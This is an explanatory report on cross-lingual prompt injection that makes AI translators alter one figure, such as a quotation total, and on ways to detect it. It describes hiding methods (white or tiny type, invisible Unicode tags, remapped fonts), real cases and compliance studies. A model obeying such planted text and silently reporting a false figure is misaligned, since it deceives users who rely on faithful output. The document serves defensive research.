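# Cross-lingual prompt injection that changes numbers in translated or summarised text

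## How text in a document can change a number in the output

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Translation tools, chat assistants and document software use these models to translate or summarise contracts, invoices and price quotations, often for readers who do not know the original language. In a prompt injection attack, text makes the model follow an instruction that neither its operator nor its user gave. The instruction can be inside the document and can concern a single figure. The reader then receives a translation with a false price, total, date or quantity, and no obvious sign of the error.

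### One stream of text

A translation tool joins the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the tool), the user's request and the text of the document into one long string, then cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes the whole sequence, computes a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats this until the translation is complete. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, describes how sources that deserve different degrees of trust end up in a single token sequence, which the same layers of the network process with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Markers show where the user's message ends and the document begins, but they are also tokens, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it was trained to.

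A sentence in the document therefore reaches the model in the same form as a sentence from the user, and its wording alone cannot show how the model should treat it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for a completed report to be sent to a certain address. That request is text to summarise if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the assistant to carry out what the document says. The model has to infer which case applies from the rest of the sequence, and it can get this wrong.

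Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and return a mocking phrase. GPT-3 returned the phrase, and did so again when the request included a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Willison compared the flaw with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site's database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's input separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely hard, perhaps impossible, given how language models work.

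David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the comparison is misleading. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks developers may never eliminate this weakness completely and advises them to limit what a successful injection can do. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data.

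Model developers have responded by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source and places the operator's and user's above any found in a document. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this by analogy with operating systems, which give some programs more privileges than others, and argued that language models were executing every instruction as if it had full privileges. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers now deliberately train models on this ranking, and ordinary training conversations reinforce it because the system's instructions nearly always prevail in them. This learned tendency lowers the chance that a planted sentence works, but it depends on the software labelling each piece of text with the right source.

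### From a hijacked task to a false figure

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application, while in an indirect one, the attacker places it in material that someone else will ask the model to process, such as a document, email or web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The planted text is called the payload. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that payloads often consist of harmless-looking sentences that do damage only in the context of the model's task.

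Thousands of indirect prompt injections already exist on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-facing servers, and confirmed about 15,400 instances. About 99% tried to override the model's task outright. The ten most common templates are requests for things such as random numbers, a story or an editorial, and none is a request for an otherwise correct summary with one altered figure. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the search started from a list of known attack phrases and would have missed a payload that used none of them.

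Task tampering is an attack that leaves the requested task in place but corrupts a value or statement in its result. The term comes from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates it with a refund dispute. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software tools on someone's behalf, must refund a buyer for a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the amount on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. An agent that accepts the buyer's claim still resolves the dispute, but with the wrong sum. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice summary reports $50 where the invoice shows $500. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a workshop announcement in which only the start time changes, from 10 to 11 a.m.

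Zhang and colleagues count planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine, whether or not it reads like a command. A seller has the right to state the total of its own quotation, so if the visible total in the original is wrong, a faithful translation repeats the error, and the fault lies in the document. But a sentence that tells the translator to replace that total is an attack under this definition, because the user asked for a faithful translation and the document has no authority over whether the translator provides one.

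### A Japanese quotation

In the invented example used throughout, a Japanese supplier sends a price quotation to a buyer who reads only English, and the buyer gives the file to an AI translation tool.

| Line | Japanese original | English version after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 units at ¥85,000 | ¥3,400,000 | ¥3,400,000 |
| 12 units at ¥250,000 | ¥3,000,000 | ¥3,000,000 |
| Installation | ¥600,000 | ¥600,000 |
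| Total | 700万円 (¥7,000,000) | ¥9,000,000 |
| Deposit, 30% | ¥2,100,000 | ¥2,100,000 |

The character 万 stands for ten thousand, so 700万円 means seven million yen. The file also contains a sentence, in a language other than Japanese or English, instructing whoever translates the document to give the total as nine million. A rival supplier might have added it to make the offer look expensive, or a dishonest middleman might have added it in the hope of pocketing the difference. Either would need only a chance to add text to the file before the buyer opens it.

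The attack then runs through five steps.

1. Someone plants the text. The attacker does not need access to the translation tool, to the buyer's request or to the model. Nor does the attacker have to alter the supplier's own words: in the attacks that Gong and colleagues study, the attacker may only add text. The true total stays in the Japanese document, where it can later serve as evidence.

2. Software extracts it. Visible text is what a person sees on the page; extracted text is what software pulls from the file and passes to the model. The two can differ, for instance when the planted sentence is white on a white background, a trick that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, mention for job applicants' CVs. If the extraction step drops the sentence, the attack ends here. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* lists the survival of the instruction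 through this processing as one of two conditions for success, next to the attacker's control of the outside data.

3. The model obeys it. This does not follow from the second step. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events, and a model that has the planted sentence in its input may ignore it, warn the user about it or translate it like any other line, in which case the buyer finds a strange request in the English text. When Khodayari and colleagues gave web pages with real injections to 13 models for summary, even the weaker models complied at most 8% of the time.

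4. A figure changes. The attacker wants ¥9,000,000 in one particular place. A model could follow the instruction badly, print both totals or change the deposit instead. The attack success rate, the usual measure in this field, is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's intended outcome appears, so for the quotation it would count the runs whose English version gives the false total.

5. A person or an agent acts on the figure. The buyer rejects the offer as too dear, or sets aside ¥2,000,000 more than the order costs. If an agent handles purchasing, it may enter the total in the accounts without anyone looking at the translation at all. Up to this point the damage consists of a wrong number on a screen.

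The attack fails if any step fails, and evidence that one step succeeded does not show that the next one did. For example, finding hidden text in a file shows only that the second step succeeded.

### Three languages

The quotation involves three languages. The document is in Japanese, the output is in English, and the payload is in a third language. A cross-lingual injection is one whose language differs from that of the document, the user's request or the output. Most injections in translation work are therefore cross-lingual, because the document and the output are in different languages and the payload can match only one of them. It helps to track which languages differ, because a different person could notice the injection in each case.

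If the planted sentence were in Japanese and in plain view, the supplier's staff could read it but the English-speaking buyer could not. If it were in English, the buyer might notice it when glancing at the original, because it would be the only line he understood. If it were in a third language, perhaps neither side could read it, but the model, trained on text in many languages, may well handle it. Chang and colleagues classify payloads by whether a reviewer can understand them once exposed, and note that this depends on the reviewer's language skills. They add that software has the same limitation. A program that screens documents for injections may not cover a language that the translating model does.

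Researchers can also vary the languages separately. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents, kept its payloads in English and translated only the surrounding documents, ten for each of 20 other languages. This design tests a language mismatch between payload and document, but not the case in the quotation, where the payload is in a language other than English that matches neither the document nor the output.

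### Why a wrong total goes unnoticed

A hijacked task is easier to notice than an altered price. A buyer who asks for a translation and gets a slogan or an advertisement knows that something has failed, and will try again or ask a colleague. The altered quotation gives the buyer no reason to look twice. The English is fluent, every line of the original is there, the goods and the supplier are correct, and ¥9,000,000 is a believable price for an order of this size. Only a reader who adds up the line items will find that they still come to ¥7,000,000.

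Checking the original does not help this buyer much, because he cannot read the words around the figures. The digits 7,000,000 appear nowhere in the Japanese text, which gives the total in units of ten thousand, as "700" beside a character he does not know. He could easily mistake this for something other than the total.

Simple automatic checks can also miss a false number. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tested what it calls value injection, in which the attacker replaces the true value with another of the same type, such as another person's username or another version number. The false value passes any check on type alone, as would a false total in yen. Chang and colleagues note a related gap in defences that track which tools an agent uses and in what order, because the agent can make the expected call with the wrong amount in it.

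Models are also worse at resisting injected instructions that ask for a plausible error than ones that ask for something unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues tested both kinds in documents for question answering, summarising and similar tasks. With three attempts per task, at least one attack seeking an unrelated outcome succeeded on 0.4% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for Claude Opus 5. Attacks seeking a plausible error succeeded at least once on 33.0% and 19.2% of tasks, respectively. These errors include false statements of every sort, so the percentages don't measure how often numbers were altered.

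A model that resists planted content may not warn anyone about it. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected content that openly set a new goal, it identified the content as manipulation in 69.2% of runs. Among the runs where it rejected the planted content, it did so least often when the content misstated a fact or the meaning of a value, which is the form a false total would naturally take.

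## Hiding an instruction in a document, and finding it

A PDF contains instructions for drawing characters in a given position, font, size and colour. A viewer follows them to produce the page a person reads. Extraction software collects the characters and usually discards the rest, so a white sentence in tiny type comes out looking like any other text. Web pages, Word files and spreadsheets also store content separately from its appearance, and most ways of hiding a payload depend on this separation.

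### What the model receives

Extraction differs by file type and by company. According to OpenAI's documentation page *File inputs*, the company's software extracts the text and an image of each page from a PDF and sends both to any model that can process images. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same procedure for Claude.

OpenAI's software takes only the text from Word files and presentations, so the model has no picture of the page to compare it with. It takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet, so the model would receive a sentence in white type in row 3 but not a total in row 1,200. OpenAI does not say how it treats hidden rows, columns and sheets. A careful user has to unhide all of them and then export each sheet as plain text, because a white cell containing white type still looks empty.

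Khodayari and colleagues gave their 13 models the same web pages as plain text, as HTML (the code used to write web pages), as the server's full response and as a structured snapshot of the displayed page. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML or snapshots and 0.2% with full responses. HTML includes the styling that hides a sentence, which gives the model a clue that something is wrong. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue. The figures for HTML and full responses were also low because these inputs were often too long for the smaller models, and between a fifth and a quarter of the runs ended in errors.

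An image of the page should help a model in a similar way, since a hidden sentence appears in the text but not in the picture. But a model that notices the difference may still act on the sentence. In November 2026, *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) described an experiment with an algebra quiz that had five numbered problems and an optional challenge. Howard made a second copy that looked identical on the page, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem and several odder additions, such as an instruction for any AI solver to identify itself. He then asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, to prepare a full answer sheet for each copy.

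Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly and mentioned that it was not on the visible page. Neither identified itself or followed the other strange requests. Howard ran each assistant only once on each copy and did not control how it processed the PDF, so the experiment cannot establish a failure rate. It suggests, however, that assistants are more likely to follow hidden text when it looks like part of the task. In a price quotation, such text could be an extra line item or a second total that looks like a correction.

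### White type, tiny type and hidden elements

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) catalogues the ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages. An attacker can give the text the same colour as the background, make it transparent, shrink it until it looks like a thin line, cover it with an image, or place it beyond the edge of the page or on a layer that the viewer does not display. A PDF can also contain characters that the viewer does not draw. In HTML, an attacker can put text in elements that the browser does not show, in comments, in metadata, or in the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud.

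The simplest check is to select everything in the file, paste it into a plain text editor and look for lines that aren't visible on the page. Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at a Korean payments institute, found an injection when he converted a report on tokenised bank deposits to text. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits Report* describes passages of transparent text on the cover and on page 9 that told AI systems to recommend RWA.io, the company that had published the report. The company said it had not known about them and was looking for the source.

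Turrin uploaded the file to four assistants and asked each to name the leading source or solution. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io, Gemini named something else, and Claude named RWA.io but warned him about the hidden instructions. He had worded the question to match the injection and had no clean copy for comparison. Since RWA.io wrote the report, an assistant might have named it even without the hidden instructions.

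A second case was discovered on paper. On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut's Superior Court filed a motion with white text telling any AI model that processed it to agree with him. Masnick (2026), in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, quotes the court's description of the text. According to Search Engine Journal, the text was in three-point type, and the court noticed it because the filings had unusual amounts of white space. The man said he was auditing the court's use of AI, and the judge sanctioned him on 6 August. The judge wrote that the attempt had hit no target, so the case is evidence that people try this, but not of whether it works.

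White text still takes up space on the page, and the gap it left in the motion exposed it. Text outside the page or in an undisplayed HTML element leaves no gap. Software can look for these methods by listing all text that is very small, close to the background colour or positioned off the page. This kind of filter needs a rule for each trick, and many of the tricks have legitimate uses. Scanned PDFs, for example, often contain an invisible text layer, and a filter that deleted invisible text would remove the text that makes them searchable.

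The filter also has to examine the same text the model will get. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skipped layers that the document's author had switched off and text beyond the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT could read both. A buyer could therefore check a quotation with pdftotext, find nothing, and upload a file whose hidden instruction reached the model.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

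Most prompt injections found on the web are hidden from visitors. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and searched for them in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Results from the two search engines brought the total to 31,206 matches. The researchers reviewed these in groups and individually to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. About 15,400 injections remained, on 11,722 pages, and about 87% of them were invisible to a visitor. More than half of the 15,400 were in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before a page, which reach a model only if the tool passes on the full response. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites.

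The researchers sorted the injections by objective and allowed one injection to have several.

| Objective | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Improve the reputation of a person, product or site | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

None of these categories or their subdivisions covers altering a figure. But the researchers warn that their search may miss injections in languages other than English. A public web archive also doesn't include private quotations and invoices.

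A payload need not contain an instruction. Search Engine Journal reports that Mohan Zhang and co-authors examined 196,682 real CVs and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. Over 90% of these injections were blocks of keywords without a command. A search for hidden text would find the keyword blocks that a search for suspicious phrases would miss.

An early experiment, from September 2025, tested how hidden HTML affects summaries using 280 web pages, half of them clean and half with instructions in metadata, image descriptions or labels for screen readers. The instructions noticeably changed over 29% of the summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 15% of those by Google's Gemma 9B. Khodayari and colleagues found much lower rates, but they used injections from real sites and counted only obedience to the instruction, while the earlier experiment used injections written for the test and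 counted noticeable changes to the summary. Neither experiment shows how often a number changed. Deleting all image descriptions would not solve the problem, because some contain real information, such as the figures in a chart.

### Characters with no visible form

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in every script, includes some invisible characters. Some join or separate neighbouring letters, and others mark the direction of the text. According to the security company Trend Micro, one group, the tag characters, has an invisible counterpart for each English letter, digit and common punctuation mark. An attacker can use them to write a whole sentence that takes up no space on the page, and anyone who copies visible text next to it may copy the hidden sentence too.

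Whether a model can read such a sentence depends on how it splits text into tokens and which tools it can use. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, asked five models trivia questions with a different answer hidden in invisible characters, and collected 8,308 responses. Without a hint or any tools, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, the rate was between 0 and 11%. It approached 100% for some models only when they could run code and had instructions for decoding the characters.

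A supplier's rival who can only add text to a quotation faces the same conditions as Graves's unhinted tests, so this method looks weak against a plain translation tool. Trend Micro, which sells a product that blocks these characters, reported success rates from about 3% to 88% on older models, with the highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its test differed from Graves's, so the figures do not contradict Graves's results.

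Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into characters, can't detect these characters because they don't show up in the picture. A filter on the extracted text works better. Price quotations almost never need tag characters, so software can safely flag any run of them. Other characters are harder to filter. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file, and found 130 that left no visible trace in any of them. The result can differ in another program, so a fixed list will never be quite right.

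A translation tool that deleted every invisible character could also damage legitimate text. Graves points out that several Indian scripts need invisible joiners to form the right letter shapes, and some emoji need them too. He recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use, such as a long unbroken run of invisible characters, and leaving isolated joiners alone.

### Fonts that display different letters

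A document stores each character as a code, and the font supplies the shape to draw for it. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how an attacker can change the table that matches codes to shapes. In the paper's example, the file stores the digit 3 but the page shows the letter "a". Extraction software normally collects the code, so the model gets a 3.

An attacker can use this to disguise a whole instruction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of AI systems that assess scientific papers, made a font that displayed an injected instruction as a harmless copyright notice. Copying the text or giving the file to a model recovered the instruction. A filter for white or tiny type misses this because the line is plainly visible.

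Fonts matter especially for numbers, because an attacker could use one to change a figure without adding an instruction. If the font drew a stored 9 as a 7, the Japanese quotation would show 700万円 on the page, but the extracted text would contain 900万円. A model that relied on that text would accurately translate it as nine million yen. Training the model to resist injected instructions would not help, because the file would contain none. But the attacker would need to alter or replace the supplier's own line, which takes more access than adding a sentence.

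Xiong and colleagues tested disguised instructions on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Instructions to repeat a company slogan succeeded in 70% of tests with PDFs and 47% with web pages. Instructions to push a political view succeeded in 63% with PDFs and 20% with web pages. The success rate rose from 10% with one copy of the instruction to as much as 50% with many copies. The models are now old and none of the instructions concerned a number, so the results are mainly evidence that remapped text reaches the model in usable form.

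The trick also works in reverse. Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, built a web page whose stored text was harmless fan fiction and a string of gibberish. A custom font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions that, if followed, would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer. In December 2025, all eleven assistants that LayerX asked about the page failed to detect the danger. They had analysed the stored text, which alone cannot reveal what a custom font displays.

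### Comparing the page with the extracted text

One check covers white type, covered text and custom fonts. The software draws the page as an image, reads it by OCR and compares the result with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably hidden.

Murray's PhantomLint program does this one block of text at a time. It first looks for wording similar to a list of suspicious phrases. If it finds any, it draws the smallest area of the page that contains the block, runs OCR on that area and lists the words that OCR did not find. It keeps the area small because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page. PhantomLint flagged the hidden instruction in all 26 documents Murray constructed and in all 113 real ones he had collected. On 3,257 accepted papers from a machine learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.09%. It took just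 over a minute per paper.

These are good results, but PhantomLint would do worse on a translated quotation. The ten phrases on its default list are all in English, and most concern job applications or paper reviews. A hidden sentence in another language might not resemble any of them, in which case the program would never compare it with the page. Two of the three false alarms came from text with non-English letters that OCR had misread, and OCR would have far more chances to misread a page of Japanese. The comparison also ignores numbers, so it would probably miss a font that changed only the digits.

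Adding numbers to the comparison would cause false alarms, because OCR can misread an 8 as a 3 or lose a decimal point in a poor scan, and each mistake looks like tampering. A person has to settle these cases by looking at the page, which is feasible for a quotation with a dozen figures but tedious for a long financial report. OCR can also read text that people cannot. Murray found that it recognised almost-white letters on a white page, and he had to blur faint areas so that the program would treat them as hidden.

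A translation tool could avoid the comparison by giving the model only the text that OCR reads from the page. Hidden instructions would mostly disappear, and a remapped font would have no effect because the model would receive the digits the buyer sees. But any digit that OCR misreads would go straight into the translation, so the buyer could get a wrong total even without an attack. For documents full of figures, it seems safer to keep both versions of the text and flag every disagreement.

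Other detectors examine how a file draws its text as well as the text itself. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a trained classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injected files in their test set. A detector that combined the text with details of how the file draws it caught 971 of 973, and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. Converting a PDF to plain text therefore removes much of the evidence that an instruction was hidden.

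The same researchers warn against expecting such results elsewhere. All their files came from known generators, and a simpler detector achieved a perfect score partly by learning traces left by the generator. When they withheld from training one type of attack, in which selected letters in the text spell out a message, the combined detector did worse than chance at telling an injected file from its harmless twin.

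### A payload in plain sight

The attacker does not have to hide the planted sentence in the Japanese quotation, because the buyer cannot read the language it is written in. It can appear in ordinary black type below the delivery terms. The extracted text then matches the page word for word, and OCR reads the sentence as well as any other. A filter finds no white type, invisible characters or abnormal font, so the file passes every test for hidden text.

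Murray designed PhantomLint not to flag documents whose instructions to AI systems are visible. His test set included six of these, and he counted a result as correct if the tool raised no alarm. This makes sense if the person looking at the page can read it, but an English-speaking buyer who sees several lines of unfamiliar writing has no reason to suspect one of them.

Software can help by dividing the document into sentences or short blocks, estimating the language of each from its script and typical letter sequences, and listing those that differ from the main language. A program that classified the whole quotation at once would label it Japanese and miss a single sentence in another language. With the division, a line of Thai or Indonesian would stand out, and the buyer could ask the supplier why it was there. He could also have that line translated without the rest of the quotation,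 so that a model that obeyed it would have no total to alter.

This check is less reliable on trade documents that mix languages for good reasons, such as those with English product names, foreign addresses or bilingual legal notices, because an attacker can place a payload among them. Short passages are also difficult to classify. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so a brief heading may look the same in both, and a table row of part numbers and prices has no identifiable language. It is unclear how many real injections the method would catch and how many legitimate lines it would flag.

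It also fails completely if the payload is in Japanese, because the payload is then in the same language as the surrounding text. Someone who reads Japanese could spot the sentence at once, so the buyer's best check may be to send the supplier the exact file he received and ask whether they wrote every line.

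## Does the language of the instruction affect whether the model obeys?

The buyer will probably miss the payload in the Japanese quotation if it is in a language he cannot read. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, though, models tended to obey planted instructions more often when these were in English, and less often when they were in a different language from the user's request. These results are evidence against the common claim that models are more likely to obey a payload in another language because developers do most of their safety training in English. Some models showed the opposite pattern, and the choice of model usually matters far more than the choice of language.

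### Why the effect could go either way

Writing the planted instruction in a language other than English may help an attacker because of how models learn the instruction hierarchy. Developers give a model examples of planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. If nearly all the examples are in English, the model may learn to spot typical English attack phrases rather than the general rule that text in a document should not change the task. It might then obey a Thai sentence with the same meaning.

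Some of the claim's appeal comes from jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to provide something its developers trained it to refuse, sometimes by asking in a less common language. But an attacker who wants a model to give a false total of nine million has no refusal to get around, because nothing about that number is forbidden. The attack works only if the model treats a sentence from the document as a command. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests in Thai won't necessarily follow more instructions that appear in a document's Thai text.

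The same imbalance in training may help the defender. Developers also teach models to follow instructions mainly in English, and *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) suggests that models may therefore comply less with commands in other languages. A model with a poor grasp of the language could also misread an order to replace one total and leave everything else alone, and could easily change the wrong figure or none. The change of language may also help the model recognise that the command did not come from the buyer, because a Thai sentence in the quotation matches neither the Japanese around it nor the buyer's English request.

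The effect of the instruction's language depends on whether a model's resistance to injected instructions or its obedience to them weakens faster outside English. To find out, researchers have to separate the effect of the injected instruction's language from the effect of a mismatch between that language and the language of the user's request. An experiment that keeps the request in English and translates only the injected instruction changes both at once, because every translation also creates a mismatch.

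### Conflicting instructions in six languages

In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) tested models with XIH-Bench, a collection of 78,894 test cases published in July 2026. In the conflict cases, the model receives two contradictory instructions, one from a higher-ranked source than the other. The researchers prepared both instructions in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese and tested all 36 combinations, so the languages of the payload and the legitimate instruction varied while the content stayed the same.

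The study ranks the operator above the user, and the user above the output of a tool, such as a web page the model has opened. It tests each pairing of these sources on four tasks. In one, the two instructions demand incompatible formats. In another, the model must translate a passage into Korean while the lower-ranked instruction tells it to answer a question about the passage. The other two test whether a planted instruction can make the model grant access without the right code or take on a different persona.

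Moon and colleagues score a model first with the higher-ranked instruction alone, then with the conflicting one added. The compliance rate is the second score divided by the first. A model that completes a task 80% of the time without a conflict and 60% of the time with one has a compliance rate of 75%. The division matters because a model might do worse in Hindi even without a conflict, and the second score alone wouldn't separate that weakness from obedience to the wrong instruction.

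The rate measures how often a planted instruction took over the task, but it doesn't capture altered details. In the Korean task, the output counts as a translation if it covers enough of the words and character sequences in a reference translation. The threshold is only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fluent translation with a false total would pass easily.

The 13 models range from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to small models that anyone can download, and none is newer than December 2025. On average, they complied with the higher-ranked instruction 3.0 percentage points more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The effect appeared in 12 of the 13 models and in all 15 language pairs, where it ranged from 2.2 points for English and Chinese to 4.0 for English and Hindi.

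Most of the gain came from cases in which a tool's output contradicted the user, which most closely resemble a sentence planted in a quotation. In these cases, compliance was 55.7% when both instructions were in the same language and 62.0% when they were in different languages. When the higher-ranked instruction came from the operator, using different languages added less than two percentage points.

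Moon and colleagues hypothesise that a change of language helps a model keep the two instructions apart, as a clearer label on each source would, but they did not examine what happens inside the models. The hypothesis fits their finding that models that followed the hierarchy less reliably gained more. The relative improvement was about 16% for Mistral's models and under 1% for OpenAI's, which had little room to improve. The effect also depended on the task. After adjusting for language, model and source, they found a benefit of 4.1 points for conflicts over format, 3.1 for the Korean translation task and none for personas.

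The languages themselves made a difference too. The table gives the average compliance with the user's instruction when a tool's output contradicted it.

| Language | User's instruction in this language | Tool's instruction in this language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| German | 63.2% | 63.1% |
| Spanish | 61.9% | 60.8% |
| French | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| Chinese | 58.5% | 58.3% |

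Models followed the user over the tool least often when the tool's instruction was in English or Chinese. The rate was five points lower with English than with German. It varied more across individual language pairs, from 52.5% when both instructions were in Chinese to 68.8% when the user's was in Spanish and the tool's in German.

Across all the conflicts, English was the hardest language to override in eight of the 13 models, Chinese in three and Hindi in two. If English safety training gave models special protection against English payloads, English should have been one of the easiest. For blunt contradictions like these, any extra resistance models have in English seems smaller than their extra readiness to obey English instructions.

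The same readiness can help the defender when the legitimate instruction is in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 71.0% of the time on average when the higher-ranked instruction was in English, and less than 60% when it was in any of the other five languages. GPT-5 averaged above 95% in every language. Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged at most 28% for any language in either position.

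### Languages a model favours

Some developers focus on certain languages. Qwen3 is especially strong in Chinese, and Mistral emphasises European languages. Moon and colleagues looked for signs that instructions in such a language have more influence on the model, an effect they call implicit authority. If this effect exists, a legitimate instruction in that language should be more effective than usual, and a planted one should be harder to override.

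Moon and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's compliance was 25.2% higher, in relative terms, when the higher-ranked instruction was in Chinese than when it was in another language. When the lower-ranked instruction was in Chinese, compliance was 6.0% lower. For Mistral-Small, the corresponding changes for German, Spanish and French together were a 17.3% increase and a 9.5% decrease. Moon and colleagues warn that a payload in a model's favoured language could keep more influence than its source justifies, and that a general test would miss this.

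The evidence for that warning is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because it depends on the Hindi results. Both models overrode Hindi payloads unusually easily, which raises the average for the other languages. Without Hindi, Qwen3-30B's compliance is 19.9% with a Chinese payload and 19.6% with one in the remaining languages, so the Chinese payload has no advantage. For Mistral-Small, removing Hindi makes payloads in German, Spanish and French slightly easier to override than those in English and Chinese.

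The advantage for legitimate instructions doesn't depend on Hindi. But it may not apply to other models from the same company, as two smaller Mistral models complied most when the legitimate instruction was in Chinese. Someone choosing a translation tool therefore cannot predict from a developer's description which language's instructions it would obey most.

### Translating only the payload

Theocharopoulos and colleagues varied only the language of the injected instruction. They asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to give each of 484 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) a score out of ten and a decision, from strong reject to strong accept. They then added an instruction to reject the paper with a low score, in white type at the bottom of the first page. They tested this instruction in English and in machine translations into Japanese, Chinese and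 Arabic. The papers, the request and the output were all in English.

| Payload language | Average change in score | Papers with a harsher decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% |

Every translation of the payload was weaker than the English original, but the Japanese one still led to a harsher decision on almost every paper. The language mismatch between the payload and the request gave Llama 3 very little protection in that case. The Chinese payload had a smaller effect, turning 22.1% of all the papers from an acceptance into a strong rejection, compared with 42.4% for the Japanese and 52.5% for the English.

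The Arabic payload changed the decision on 37.0% of papers, but almost half of these changes were in the paper's favour. This looks more like disruption from the extra text than obedience to the instruction. Theocharopoulos and colleagues think that Llama 3 may follow Arabic instructions less reliably because its training centred on English. Another possibility is that the Arabic sentence did not reach the model intact, because extraction software can scramble right-to-left text. The researchers do not report checking for this. A harmless Arabic sentence in the same position would have helped to show how much of the effect came from the instruction.

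This is the closest of these experiments to a false total, because the score is a number. But Llama 3 had to choose the score using its own judgement, while a translator only needs to copy a correct figure from the document. A model whose judgements are easy to sway may be more reliable when copying figures.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, also changed only the language of the planted text. They tested models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. They inserted an instruction in one of eight languages into the passages and measured how often the models rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had.

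| Language of the planted instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was far more vulnerable to injected instructions in English than in any other language tested. On Qwen3-32B, Russian instructions worked best, and English did no better than Vietnamese. Arabic hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B but almost doubled Qwen3-32B's error rate. Swahili and Irish, for which models have much less training text, had weak effects on both models.

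Small differences in these results mean little, because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. Elsewhere, Vo and colleagues give error rates of 19% and 23% for passages without planted text, three points lower than in their main results. They also report a statistical test that found significant effects of both language and model, but its details fit three models and eleven language conditions instead of the two models and eight languages they describe. The large gaps, such as 69% against 38% on GPT-OSS-20B, don't depend on that test.

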